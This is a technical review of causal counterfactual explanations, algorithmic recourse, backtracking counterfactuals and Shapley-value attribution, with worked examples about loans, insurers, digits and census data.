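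Either of two conditions rules this out for methods that do not intervene on effects. The first is that the unobserved influences take new, independent values before the person reapplies, as the weather and the choice of examination questions might. The second is that those influences stay the same but the features are equally informative about them before and after the person acts, which is true of linear models with additive noise. Under either condition, König and colleagues can guarantee performative validity for improvement-focused recourse, but not for ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse.

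They also simulated, in six settings, what happens when a third of the retraining data comes from people who have acted on a recommendation. Five settings were artificial, and the sixth used a linear causal model fitted to data on college grades. On the college data, the acceptance rate for people who followed nearest counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by about 80 percentage points after retraining. It fell by 85 to 98 points in four of the artificial settings, but by only 1 to 16 in the fifth. The rate didn't fall in any setting for people who followed improvement-focused recourse.

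These figures show how bad the problem can get and are not a forecast. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change so that the methods would differ. They also assumed that every rejected person in the simulation followed the advice. If causes were easier to change, causal recourse would recommend changing them too, and its results would be closer to those of improvement-focused recourse.

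An institution can also change its model instead of its advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup warn that this may reduce accuracy, because features that people can game, such as symptoms, are often highly predictive. Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that remains accurate after people respond to it. They assume a linear score with weights w and effort costs that grow with the square of the change. The best action for each person is then

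a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w,

where C is now the matrix of costs, G adds up each feature's direct and indirect effects, and κ sets how strongly people respond. People therefore put more effort into features whose total effect on the score is large for their cost. Avasarala and colleagues retrain the model on the predicted responses until its weights settle. The more strongly people responded, the more this model outperformed one trained without considering their responses. On the loan data, however, retraining from scratch each time failed to settle when responses were strong, though the updates kept shrinking when the model changed in small steps.

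### Reapplying is a new decision

Even advice that makes people better qualified can fail when they compete for limited places. If many of them raise their scores, the score needed for acceptance can rise too, even though the scoring model stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) addresses this problem with a method that chooses who gets recommendations and what score each person should aim for. Individual targets made the advice more reliable but took more effort to follow, while a common target was generally the better compromise when moderate reliability was enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses the same problem over repeated rounds, in which rejected candidates reapply alongside new ones. It trains a system to account for how its recommendations will change the pool of applicants.

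As in the school tutoring example, a structural counterfactual can also mislead if the person's background variables change before the next decision. Plečko and colleagues calculate how much this matters for a student who failed an exam and will retake it in two weeks after attending office hours with a teaching assistant. Her score is

T := X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where X is 1 if she attends and 0 if she doesn't, the other three are independent standard normal variables, and she needs at least 1 to pass. She didn't attend the first time and scored 0. The structural counterfactual adds 1 to her score, so it says she would have passed.

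Two weeks later her ability will be the same, but her stress and sleep will have new values. Given her first score, her new score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so she has only a 50% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, she would need help that adds about 3.3 points instead of 1. Plečko and colleagues look for the action that takes the least effort while making success likely enough at the second attempt. If an institution has records of the same people before and after they acted, their method can use these records to estimate how much of each person's background persists.

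## Does respecting causal structure mean intervening, or leaving the causal laws unbroken?

Critics who want explanations to respect causal structure disagree about what that requires. Karimi and colleagues treat a counterfactual as an intervention, which replaces the equation for each changed feature. Others object that this breaks the causal laws an explanation should respect. They prefer backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation and change the background variables instead.

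In a deterministic model, the equations and the background variables determine every feature, so a feature can differ only if the equations or the background variables differ. According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, most philosophers have followed David Lewis, who kept the background conditions fixed and imagined a "small miracle" that breaks a law of nature just enough to produce the change. Pearl replaced the miracle with an intervention. Several philosophers now argue for keeping the laws and changing the background conditions.

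Intervening and backtracking can give opposite answers, as in Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not shot? An intervention stops only that rifleman, as if his rifle had jammed, so the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Backtracking keeps the rule that the riflemen always obey, so the first would have held his fire only if the court had given no order. In that case the second would not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive.

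The method of Wachter et al. neither intervenes nor keeps the causal laws unbroken. It holds every other feature at its actual value, so effects don't respond to a change, and it doesn't account for how the change could have come about. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, objects that it departs from the interventional reading. Mahajan et al. and Crupi et al. object that it ignores violations of causal laws, and their own methods, the causal proximity loss and CEILS, amount to a kind of backtracking.

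### Saying what stays fixed and what responds

Beckers distinguishes three ways to read "the output would have been different if these features had been different":

- Every other feature keeps its actual value. This is the reading of Wachter and colleagues.
- Nobody touches the other features, so they respond as the equations dictate. This is the usual reading in work on causation.
- Some named features keep their actual values and the rest respond. Beckers calls the fixed features, W, the witness.

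The earlier applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, and her salary plus five times her savings must reach $225,000. She needs a salary of $100,000 if her savings stay fixed, but only $85,000 if her savings rise with her salary.

The lower figure can still mislead her. Having heard only about salary, she might conclude that her savings don't matter and spend $1,000 of them. With a salary of $85,000, she would then have $27,000 in savings and a total of $220,000, and the lender would refuse her.

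Beckers therefore adds a second set, N, of features that nobody may interfere with, because they carry the effect of the change to the output. A full counterfactual explanation has the form "X = x rather than x′, relative to W and N". Setting X to x and W to its actual values must guarantee the actual output, whatever happens to the remaining features, as long as nobody interferes with N. Setting X to x′ instead must guarantee a different output under the same conditions. For the applicant, the explanation is that she earns $75,000 rather than $85,000, given her initial deposit of $2,500 (the part of her savings that doesn't come from her salary), and provided that her savings still depend on her salary and deposit as before.

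Beckers proves that if no feature affects any other, the same changes would alter the output under all three readings. Methods that assume independent features therefore can't distinguish between the readings.

Keeping a feature fixed can also reveal an explanation that letting it respond would hide. In Beckers's example of a hiring process, Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects every applicant who isn't religious. A religious applicant would also have been rejected if she weren't religious, so on the usual causal reading her religion made no difference. But Cindy did not reject her. If we keep Cindy's decision fixed and change only the applicant's religion, the applicant gets the job, which is the explanation she needs to complain about Billy.

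Beckers defines a weaker notion, the actual cause, for cases where no single change would have altered the output. For example, an applicant with a salary of $250,000, an initial deposit of $50,000 and savings of $125,000 would have got the loan on any salary, because the deposit alone brings her to $250,000. But her salary guarantees the loan whatever happens to her savings, and a salary of $200,000 would not. Beckers therefore counts "$250,000 rather than $200,000" as an actual cause of the approval. She would want to know this before taking a lower-paid job and spending her savings.

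### One supposition, several answers

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* compares the interventional and backtracking readings on a model with three features:

X := U_X
Y := X + U_Y
Z := X + Y + U_Z.

The background variables are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe (X, Y, Z) = (1, 2, 2), so abduction gives (U_X, U_Y, U_Z) = (1, 1, −1). What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

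The intervention do(Y = 3) discards the equation for Y. X stays at 1, because Y doesn't affect it, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking keeps the equation, so X and U_Y must add up to 3, which is true of infinitely many pairs of values.

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Keep X and Z fixed, as Wachter and colleagues would | 1 | 2 |
| Intervene on Y | 1 | 3 |
| Backtrack, changing only U_Y | 1 | 3 |
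| Backtrack, changing only U_X | 2 | 4 |
| Backtrack, changing both by half a unit | 1.5 | 3.5 |

To choose among the backtracking answers, one needs to say which changes to the background are more likely. The paper introduces the backtracking conditional for this, written P_B(u* | u). For each actual setting u of the background variables, it gives a probability distribution over counterfactual settings u*. A natural choice favours settings close to the actual one:

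P_B(u* | u) ∝ exp(−d(u*, u)),

where d is a distance between backgrounds. The calculation then takes three steps.

1. **Cross-world abduction.** Consider pairs of actual and counterfactual backgrounds, weighted by P(u) × P_B(u* | u). Keep only the pairs in which u produces the observed facts and u* produces the supposition.
2. **Marginalisation.** Add up the weights over the actual backgrounds, which leaves a distribution over u* alone.
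3. **Prediction.** Run the unchanged equations on u*.

In the example, suppose that each counterfactual background variable is normal, centred on its actual value, with variance σ_X² for U_X and σ_Y² for U_Y. Y has to rise by 1, and the two variables share the rise in proportion to their variances. If r = σ_X²/σ_Y², the average answer is

X = 1 + r/(1 + r), Z = 3 + r/(1 + r).

If the variances are equal, the answer is 1.5 and 3.5. If U_X hardly ever changes, r is near zero and the answer approaches the intervention's answer. If U_Y hardly ever changes, the answer approaches 2 and 4.

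The backtracking conditional can also ignore what actually happened and draw a new background from the population. The average answer is then X = 1.5 and Z = 4.5, the averages among people whose Y is 3. Depending on the conditional chosen, the answer can therefore range from the interventional one to a purely distributional one.

To explain a classifier, the paper adds the classifier's output to the causal model as a variable. The explanation is the most probable input x*, given the desired output y* and the actual input and output. It describes the most likely way the other decision could have come about.

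### Unbroken laws exclude very little

Backtracking never breaks a causal law, but in the example it still rules out no profiles. Each feature has its own background variable, which can take any value, so the equations can produce any combination of X, Y and Z. Even the answer that keeps X and Z fixed, (1, 3, 2), obeys every law if the background is (1, 2, −2). That answer scores badly only because it changes U_Z as well as U_Y.

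Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that if the background variables can be recovered exactly from the features, the interventional answer is always one of the backtracking answers. This is because one can work out which background would have produced it under the original equations. Backtracking therefore differs from intervention in how it ranks profiles, which is by the distance between backgrounds.

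An intervention also doesn't have to leave the data manifold. In the example, the interventional answer (1, 3, 3) and the answer that backtracks through X, (2, 3, 4), have the same density. Splitting the change evenly gives a density only 28% higher. The answer that keeps X and Z fixed has less than a quarter of the interventional answer's density.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* argues that keeping the causal laws intact keeps a counterfactual closer to the data manifold. That holds only if the conditional favours background values that are likely in the population as well as close to the actual ones. With the normal conditional above and σ² = 1, the background variables have variance 1 in the population but 2 across the counterfactual worlds, so unusual people are more common in those worlds.

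The causal laws do rule out some profiles when a feature has no background variable of its own. If Y := X, no background makes Y differ from X, so we can't answer "what if Y had been different while X stayed the same?" by backtracking, though we can always answer it by intervening. The firing squad is a model of this kind, since its only background variable is the court's decision.

An appendix to the paper sketches a way to combine the two readings by giving each equation a switch. The equation applies when the switch is at its normal setting, and at any other setting the feature takes the value shown on the switch. A modeller can then say how likely a broken law is compared with a changed background. In the rifleman example, the modeller compares the probability that the rifle jammed with the probability that the court gave no order, whereas Pearl's reading always assumes that the rifle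 jammed.

### What the causal graph adds to a generative model

If backtracking leaves the equations alone, it may not matter which way the arrows point. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* proves a version of this. Suppose two causal models have the same solution, meaning that they turn every setting of the same background variables into the same features. Then they give the same backtracking answers under any conditional, whatever their graphs. Its example has three models with a single background variable U:

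- X := U, Y := X
- Y := U, X := Y
- X := U, Y := U.

All three models produce X = Y = U, so if X had been 5 with the causal laws unbroken, Y would have been 5 too. But the intervention do(X = 5) changes Y only in the first model.

A decoder also turns hidden codes into features, so someone without a causal graph might use a generative model instead. This works only if the generative model produces the same features as the causal model for each setting of the background variables. Many models fit the same data without meeting this condition.

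The insurer has two models, one in which exercise improves sleep and one in which sleep drives exercise. With every background variable scaled to variance 1, suppose the average customer had an exercise score of 2. If exercise improves sleep, only the background of exercise needs to change, and her sleep score rises to 1.2. If sleep drives exercise, the change can come from her sleep, from the background of exercise, or from both. Minimizing the sum of squared changes also gives a sleep score of 1.2.

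The match is no coincidence. For any linear model with normal background variables of this kind, the sum of squared changes to the background equals

(x* − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x* − x),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. That expression contains nothing but the data distribution and the two profiles. Anyone who measures distance this way can do without the graph.

The graph matters again if we minimise the sum of absolute changes, which favours changing few things. The answer is still 1.2 when exercise improves sleep. When sleep drives exercise, the smallest change is now to the background of exercise alone, and the customer's sleep score stays at 0. We need a causal model to know which background variable belongs to which feature whenever we want to treat these variables differently, whether by changing only a few or by holding some fixed.

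### Backtracking with images

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, made backtracking practical for images. Their method, DeepBC, needs a known causal graph and trains a separate generative model for each equation, either a normalising flow or a variational autoencoder. It then looks for the background u′ that minimises

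Σᵢ wᵢ ‖u′ᵢ − uᵢ‖², subject to F_S(u′) = x*_S,

where x*_S are the supposed values of some set S of features. A large weight wᵢ marks a background variable as hard to change. A second version samples many counterfactuals instead of returning only the best one.

The first test of DeepBC used handwritten digits. In this dataset, the thickness of a stroke affects its brightness, and both affect the image. When asked for a brighter digit, DeepBC also made it thicker, like the bright digits in the data. Intervening on brightness left the thickness unchanged, so it produced thin, bright digits, which are rare in the data. When asked for a thicker digit, both methods gave the same result, because thickness has no causes in the graph for backtracking to change.

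They also trained a version with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed. The brightness that went with a given thickness was the same under every distance they tried when the graph was correct, but depended on which distance they used when the arrow was reversed. The shortcut for linear models doesn't apply here because the relation between the two features is curved.

Kladny and colleagues suspect that a non-causal generative model could sometimes backtrack correctly without a graph, if the distance treats all directions in the space of codes alike and the images arise in a suitably simple way. This works in the insurer example, but they don't expect it to work in general, because one can't tell from an image alone which underlying features it has or how they affect one another.

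An experiment with DeepBC on photographs of celebrities shows what goes wrong without the causal graph. The model has four attributes, and age and gender affect both beard and baldness. The starting photograph showed an elderly woman, and the question was what would have been different if the person had had a beard, with only a few changes allowed. DeepBC changed the gender and kept the age. Baldness then increased too, because the model has learned that old men are often bald. A comparison method that counted changes to the attributes themselves also changed the gender, but it left baldness alone because altering it would have counted as another change.

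Another advantage of separate equations over a single generative model is that one can replace them individually. Kladny and colleagues replaced the learned equation for beards with one in which women usually have them, and kept everything else. This produced a counterfactual for a world that the training data don't describe.

### Staying close in two senses

DeepBC measures distance only between backgrounds, so its answer may look quite different from the factual instance. Fatemi and colleagues proposed a compromise called BRACE, which minimises

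d_X(x, x′) + λ d_U(u, u′), subject to h(x′) = y′.

Here d_X is the distance between the features, d_U the distance between the backgrounds that produce them, and y′ the desired decision. With λ = 0 this is the method of Wachter and colleagues, even though x′ still obeys every equation. As λ grows, it approaches DeepBC.

They tested it on the German credit records, with the causal graph that Karimi and colleagues had used. One applicant was a 24-year-old woman whom the model rated high-risk. The monthly payment below is the loan divided by the number of months, ignoring interest.

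| | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual instance | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Causal recourse | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE gives the most useful explanation. The woman can presumably afford about $90 a month, and repaying the same loan in 33 months would raise the monthly payment by 46%. BRACE limits the increase to 25% when λ is 1.2. They criticise DeepBC for changing every feature, including age.

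By their own standard, though, DeepBC does better, because it keeps the monthly payment closest to the original. The same is true for their other applicant, a 27-year-old man who wanted $14,027 over 60 months. His payment would rise by 64% under causal recourse, 50% under BRACE with λ = 1.2, and 21% under DeepBC. However, DeepBC's counterfactual involves a smaller loan and a wait of several years.

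The comparison with causal recourse also depends on which features the applicant can change directly. In Karimi and colleagues' experiment, the repayment period could change only through the size of the loan. Fatemi and colleagues let causal recourse change it directly. Because the period affects no other feature in the graph, causal recourse then returns the same answer as the nearest counterfactual.

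Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, for linear models, some value of λ gives an instance at least as close to the factual instance as the one from causal recourse, with the background equally far from the actual background. The proof assumes that an action's cost is the total change in the features, whereas Karimi and colleagues counted only deliberate changes.

BRACE has the practical advantage of not having to choose which features to intervene on. With 20 features, causal recourse has more than a million sets to consider. But the user must choose λ, and for the woman in the table, raising it from 1 to 1.2 took another $351 off the loan.

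### Choosing which background variables may change

When every background variable can change, an explanation may rely on changes to variables that are irrelevant or that the user wanted to keep fixed. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (October 2026) therefore has the modeller choose a scope, which is the set of background variables that can change. All the others keep their actual values.

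In the X, Y, Z model, a scope containing only U_Y gives X = 1 and Z = 3, the same answer as the intervention. A scope containing only U_X gives X = 2 and Z = 4. A scope containing both gives a distribution over mixtures of the two. A scope containing only U_Z gives no answer, because U_Z has no effect on Y. Full backtracking gives the same average answer as the scope with U_X and U_Y, but it adds uncertainty about Z because it needlessly lets U_Z vary.

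*Natural Counterfactuals with Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also restricts backtracking, allowing it, as its title suggests, only where necessary. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* describes this method as restricting variation to a learned manifold. On that principle, an intervention is acceptable as long as its result is realistic. In the digits example, making a stroke brighter would require changing its thickness only if the increase in brightness were large.

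The 2026 paper tests scopes on the Adult census records, using a causal graph from earlier work and a classifier that predicts high income from education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation. For each of 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, it draws 1,000 alternative backgrounds and counts how many lead to a favourable prediction. A setting ρ controls how similar each alternative is to the person's actual background, from 0, where the variables in the scope take fresh values from the population, to 1, where they don't change.

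| Background variables in the scope | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 7.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| All four of the classifier's features | 8.2% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Every variable in the model | 8.9% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

A scope restricts changes to the background but does not directly restrict the features. With only the background of education free to change and ρ at 0, education rose in 99.6% of the successful alternatives. Weekly hours also rose in 77% of them and occupation changed in 63%, because education affects both. Someone who wants hours to stay fixed has to specify that separately, as Beckers does with a witness.

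The figures also show how much the answer depends on ρ, which we can't learn from data. A dataset may show how backgrounds vary across people, but not which counterfactual background goes with which actual one, because nobody appears in both worlds. The paper concludes that the modeller must justify this choice on scientific grounds or report results for a range of choices.

The paper also measures how much the choice affects the results. It looks at what share of the people who move from an unfavourable decision to a favourable one have at least a bachelor's degree in the counterfactual world. If we discard the pairing between worlds and keep only the separate distribution of each, that share could be anything from 0 to 100% in 16 of 18 combinations of scope, ρ and sex. Knowing how many people make that move narrows the range to a median width of about 12 percentage points, but observational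 data don't usually reveal that number either.

Interventions avoid the pairing problem by keeping every background variable the same, but they still assume that each person has a definite background to keep. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) argues that this assumption can fail even in simple settings. Some probabilistic causal models have no deterministic version in which every added variable stands for something real, so Pearl's three steps have no real background values to recover. Beckers defines counterfactual probabilities for such models directly, provided that the model includes every cause of each feature.

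### Diagnosis and advice

The loan applicant with a salary of £40,000 and savings of £11,000 shows which reading suits which purpose. In her causal model, savings are a fifth of salary plus a personal amount. If an intervention raises her savings to £15,000, her salary stays the same and her total is £100,000. If we backtrack through salary instead, her salary is £60,000 and her total is £120,000, because she would have to earn that much to save £15,000 without being thriftier.

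The second answer is misleading as advice. If the bank required £110,000, that answer would imply that savings of £15,000 were enough. But if she saved another £4,000, the bank would still refuse her, because saving money doesn't raise her salary. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* accepts that recourse needs interventions for this reason.

The same answer is informative as a diagnosis. Someone who asks why the applicant has so little saved wants to know what would have led to more savings, such as a higher salary. An intervention can't show this, because it discards the equation that links savings to their causes. The paper therefore recommends backtracking for understanding or diagnosing a decision, and also for contesting one.

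Backtracking can still produce sound advice if it is allowed to change only the background of the feature the person will act on. A raise, for example, changes only the background of salary, so the applicant's savings respond just as they would under an intervention. CEILS relies on this equivalence. For advice, the choice of what may change therefore often matters more than whether causal laws are broken.

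A suitable scope is not enough to turn a diagnosis into advice. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* gives two conditions for replacing a change to the background with a change to the features themselves. The chosen features must carry all the effects of the background change, and the choice of new values must not depend on hidden facts about how the person would respond. Both conditions hold in the Adult experiment because the classifier sees only its four features. Even so, the result is advice only if the person can change education, employer, hours and occupation together, and if doing so makes a favourable decision likely enough.

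An applicant can sometimes contest a decision without backtracking. If her salary was mistyped, the method of Wachter and colleagues is enough, because it changes only that entry. If she suspects discrimination, she may want to keep some features fixed, like Cindy's decision in the hiring example.

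## Must an explanation of a model obey the causal structure of the world?

A model is a function, and anyone who can run it can set each input independently. To find out what a lender's program returns for a salary of £50,000 and savings of £11,000, you type in those two numbers. It doesn't matter whether a higher salary would have raised the savings. On this view, you can answer questions about the program without a causal model of the features, and adding one confuses claims about the program with claims about people.

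### Changing a person and changing a file

Suppose the health insurer drops exercise from its formula and gives the discount to anyone whose sleep score is at least 1. It still records both scores, and exercise, X₁, improves sleep, X₂:

X₂ := 0.6 × X₁ + U₂.

The average customer, at (0, 0), doesn't get the discount. If she raises her exercise to 2, her sleep rises to 1.2 and she gets it. But if a clerk changes only the exercise entry in her file to 2, she still doesn't get it, because the program's formula doesn't contain exercise. "More exercise would have got her the discount" and "the exercise score makes no difference to the program" are both true. The first statement describes the customer and the program together, and the second describes only the program.

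Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, keep the two apart by distinguishing a person's true features from the inputs that someone feeds into the algorithm. If I₁ and I₂ are the inputs, the insurer's causal model gains two equations:

I₁ := X₁
I₂ := X₂,

and the program gives the discount if I₂ is at least 1. The intervention do(X₁ = 2) produces the inputs (2, 1.2) and a discount. The intervention do(I₁ = 2) produces (2, 0) and a refusal. No arrow runs from one input to the other, so the second result would be the same if sleep drove exercise, or if a stressful job harmed both. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the only causal knowledge such a question requires is that the inputs cause the output.

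Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, call questions and explanations M-type if they concern only the model and W-type if they also concern the world it describes. They regard a loan decision as a subtle case. The bank's model is the mechanism that decides who gets a loan, so an explanation of the model also explains the last step of what happens in the world, from inputs to decision. It doesn't cover how an applicant's features affect one another, or whether she would repay.

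They also deny that an ordinary counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because an intervention on the applicant's salary may change her savings too. Janzing and colleagues' distinction offers a way around this objection. In the enlarged causal model, changing only the salary input is an ordinary intervention that doesn't affect the savings input. The explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed are then structural counterfactuals about the file, which is why they work well when a salary has been mistyped.

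### Credit for a feature that the model never uses

Researchers have debated the same question about Shapley values, a popular way to divide a model's output among its features. The calculation starts from the average output and reveals a person's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

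The dispute is about what to assume for the features not yet revealed. If S is the set of revealed features, the two main options are

- **observational:** E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which averages over people who share the revealed values
- **interventional:** E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which sets the revealed inputs and draws the rest from the whole population.

Suppose a customer has an exercise score of 2 and a sleep score of 1.2, and the model's output is the sleep score, which averages 0. In the observational version, if we learn her exercise score first, her expected sleep score rises to 1.2, and learning her actual sleep score adds nothing. If we learn her sleep score first, it adds 1.2 and exercise adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.6, although the model never uses exercise. In the interventional version, setting the exercise input changes nothing in either order, so exercise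 gets 0 and sleep gets 1.2.

Janzing and colleagues consider the credit for exercise a mistake. They recommend the interventional version in general and criticise attempts to improve SHAP, a widely used program, by making it follow the correlations in the data more closely.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which intervenes on the real features and lets their effects follow. For the same customer, the result depends on the causal direction.

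| Version | Credit for exercise | Credit for sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, on the inputs | 0 | 1.2 |
| Observational | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Causal, if exercise improves sleep | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Causal, if sleep drives exercise | 0 | 1.2 |

The causal version can also split each feature's credit into direct and indirect parts. If exercise improves sleep, all of the credit for exercise is indirect, so the reader can see that exercise affects the prediction by improving sleep, even though exercise isn't in the formula.

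Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor observational values are right in general. Using American health records, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, while the observational value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model does use.

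They then looked for a task that suited each version. For the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was close to inevitable. In a linear model the interventional value of feature i is

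βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average, and that is exactly how much the score changes when someone sets the feature to its average and holds the rest fixed. The test confirms that these values describe the model. It doesn't show that an applicant could follow them, since one of the features was age.

The second task was to find the genes behind a response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model designed to use few features, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to those the model had dropped. A model that spreads its weights over correlated genes already gives credit to more of them, so interventional values also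 worked better with that model. Which genes the model used did not matter in this task, because the model was only a means of learning about biology.

The disagreement continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the position of Janzing and colleagues with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the observational version for risk management. It asks authors to state which version they compute. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its fairness audit on American census data using both versions.

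### What an auditor learns by changing one entry

Auditors have a particular reason to want inputs that no real change could produce. Suppose two lenders approve anyone who scores at least 50. Lender A's score is income in thousands of pounds, plus 5 points for men. Lender B's score is income alone. Women in this labour market earn £6,000 less than they would as men. Both lenders refuse a woman who earns £47,000.

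| Change | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47, refused | 47, refused |
| Sex entry only | 52, approved | 47, refused |
| Sex, with income responding | 58, approved | 53, approved |

Changing only the sex entry reveals that lender A's formula favours men. The causally consistent change gives the same decision at both lenders, so it can't show which of them uses sex. But it does show that lender B passes on a disadvantage from the labour market, which the simpler test doesn't reveal. An auditor may want to know about both problems, but they are separate and need different remedies.

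Observational Shapley values can help with the second complaint. Chen and colleagues note that these values can reveal when a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, even after someone has removed the feature itself.

Constraints on explanations can hide lender A's rule entirely. If a recourse method treats sex as immutable, both lenders tell the refused woman that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more income. This is reasonable advice in both cases, but lender A's explanation leaves out the fact she would most want to know, which is that its rule uses sex.

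The insurer example has a similar problem. Suppose the insurer had promised not to use exercise data. With a causally consistent explanation, it could truthfully tell a customer that she would have got the discount if she had exercised more. She might then wrongly accuse it of breaking its promise.

### Faithful or plausible

Requiring explanations to be plausible can also conceal a model's flaws. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified each result as a 7 with high confidence. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and another method's image looked like an adversarial example. Only REVISE, which searches the codes of a generative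 model, produced something that looked like a 7. But the generative model had learned what a 7 looks like from the data, so the image is weak evidence that the classifier had learned this too.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties:

- A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from p(x | y′), the true distribution of instances in the desired class y′.
- It is faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the model itself has learned for that class.

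An ordinary classifier doesn't generate instances, so they have to extract the second distribution from it. They start from a random input and repeatedly nudge it towards a higher raw score for the desired class, adding a little noise each time. The resulting inputs are samples of what the model treats as typical of the class. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real instances of the class.

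Their method, ECCCo, minimises

L(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ Ω(x′).

The first two terms are the usual ones for validity and distance. E, the energy, is the negative of the model's raw score for the desired class, so a low energy means that x′ is typical under the model. Ω penalizes uncertainty. It grows with the number of labels that can't be confidently excluded for x′, based on the model's results on held-out data. ECCCo needs no separate model of the data.

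These results are for California housing data, and lower figures are better. One set of explanations is for a group of ordinary neural networks, and the other is for networks that also learned to generate realistic instances.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Generative: unfaithfulness | Generative: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
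| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE halved implausibility but barely changed unfaithfulness, while ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by 9% but increased implausibility by 72%. Altmeyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned an unrealistic representation of the data, which a plausible explanation would hide. For the generative networks, REVISE and ECCCo did about equally well on both measures, so plausibility and faithfulness conflicted much less.

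The effect on faithfulness is modest. It was smaller still on digits with the simple network (0.243 for ECCCo against 0.248 for REVISE). ECCCo also had an advantage, because its search lowers the same energy used to generate the samples for scoring.

A more basic problem with the measure is that two models that agree on every possible input can have different "faithful" counterfactuals. A classifier computes its probabilities by comparing the classes' raw scores, so adding the same amount to every class's score at some input leaves its prediction there unchanged, but this change alters the energy and hence the samples. The problem matters less for the generative networks, whose training gives the energy a meaning.

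Altmeyer and colleagues didn't test causal constraints, but their argument extends to them, because a causal graph drawn up by experts is also a source of realism from outside the model. If a model has learned to score people higher for a Master's degree at any age, an explanation that always adds two years to the person's age doesn't show how the model treats the degree alone.

### Do inputs that never occur matter?

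Those who want explanations to stay on the data manifold reply that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may not matter. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that the usual way of calculating Shapley values combines features from different instances and runs the model on the highly unrealistic results. For an image of a digit, this means replacing some of its pixels with pixels from other images. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its response to them may be arbitrary.

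Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values with an example that can also be used against them. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model's output is the first feature. For someone with (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Interventional values give all of this to the first feature, and observational values give each feature 0.25. A second model, whose output is the second feature, gives the same output as the first for every real person, and its observational values are the same too. But its interventional values give the whole 0.5 to the second feature, because they depend on the model's output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

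The difference between the two models matters only if the features could stop varying together, through a data-entry error or a change in the population. The models would then treat people differently.

The example also shows a weakness in audits that change one entry. If the first feature is a protected attribute and the second is a perfect proxy for it, the second model passes the audit but treats everyone exactly as the first model does. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can also be deliberately built to look harmless on unrealistic test inputs while remaining biased against real people.

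These objections apply to inputs that are far from the data, but many useful audit inputs are close to it. When the auditor changes only the woman's sex entry at lender A, the new input describes a man who earns £47,000. There are plenty of such men, so the input is plausible even though it isn't causally feasible for her. An auditor can therefore guard against arbitrary or manipulated behaviour by requiring inputs to be on-manifold, or close to the data, without requiring them to obey the causal relations among the features.

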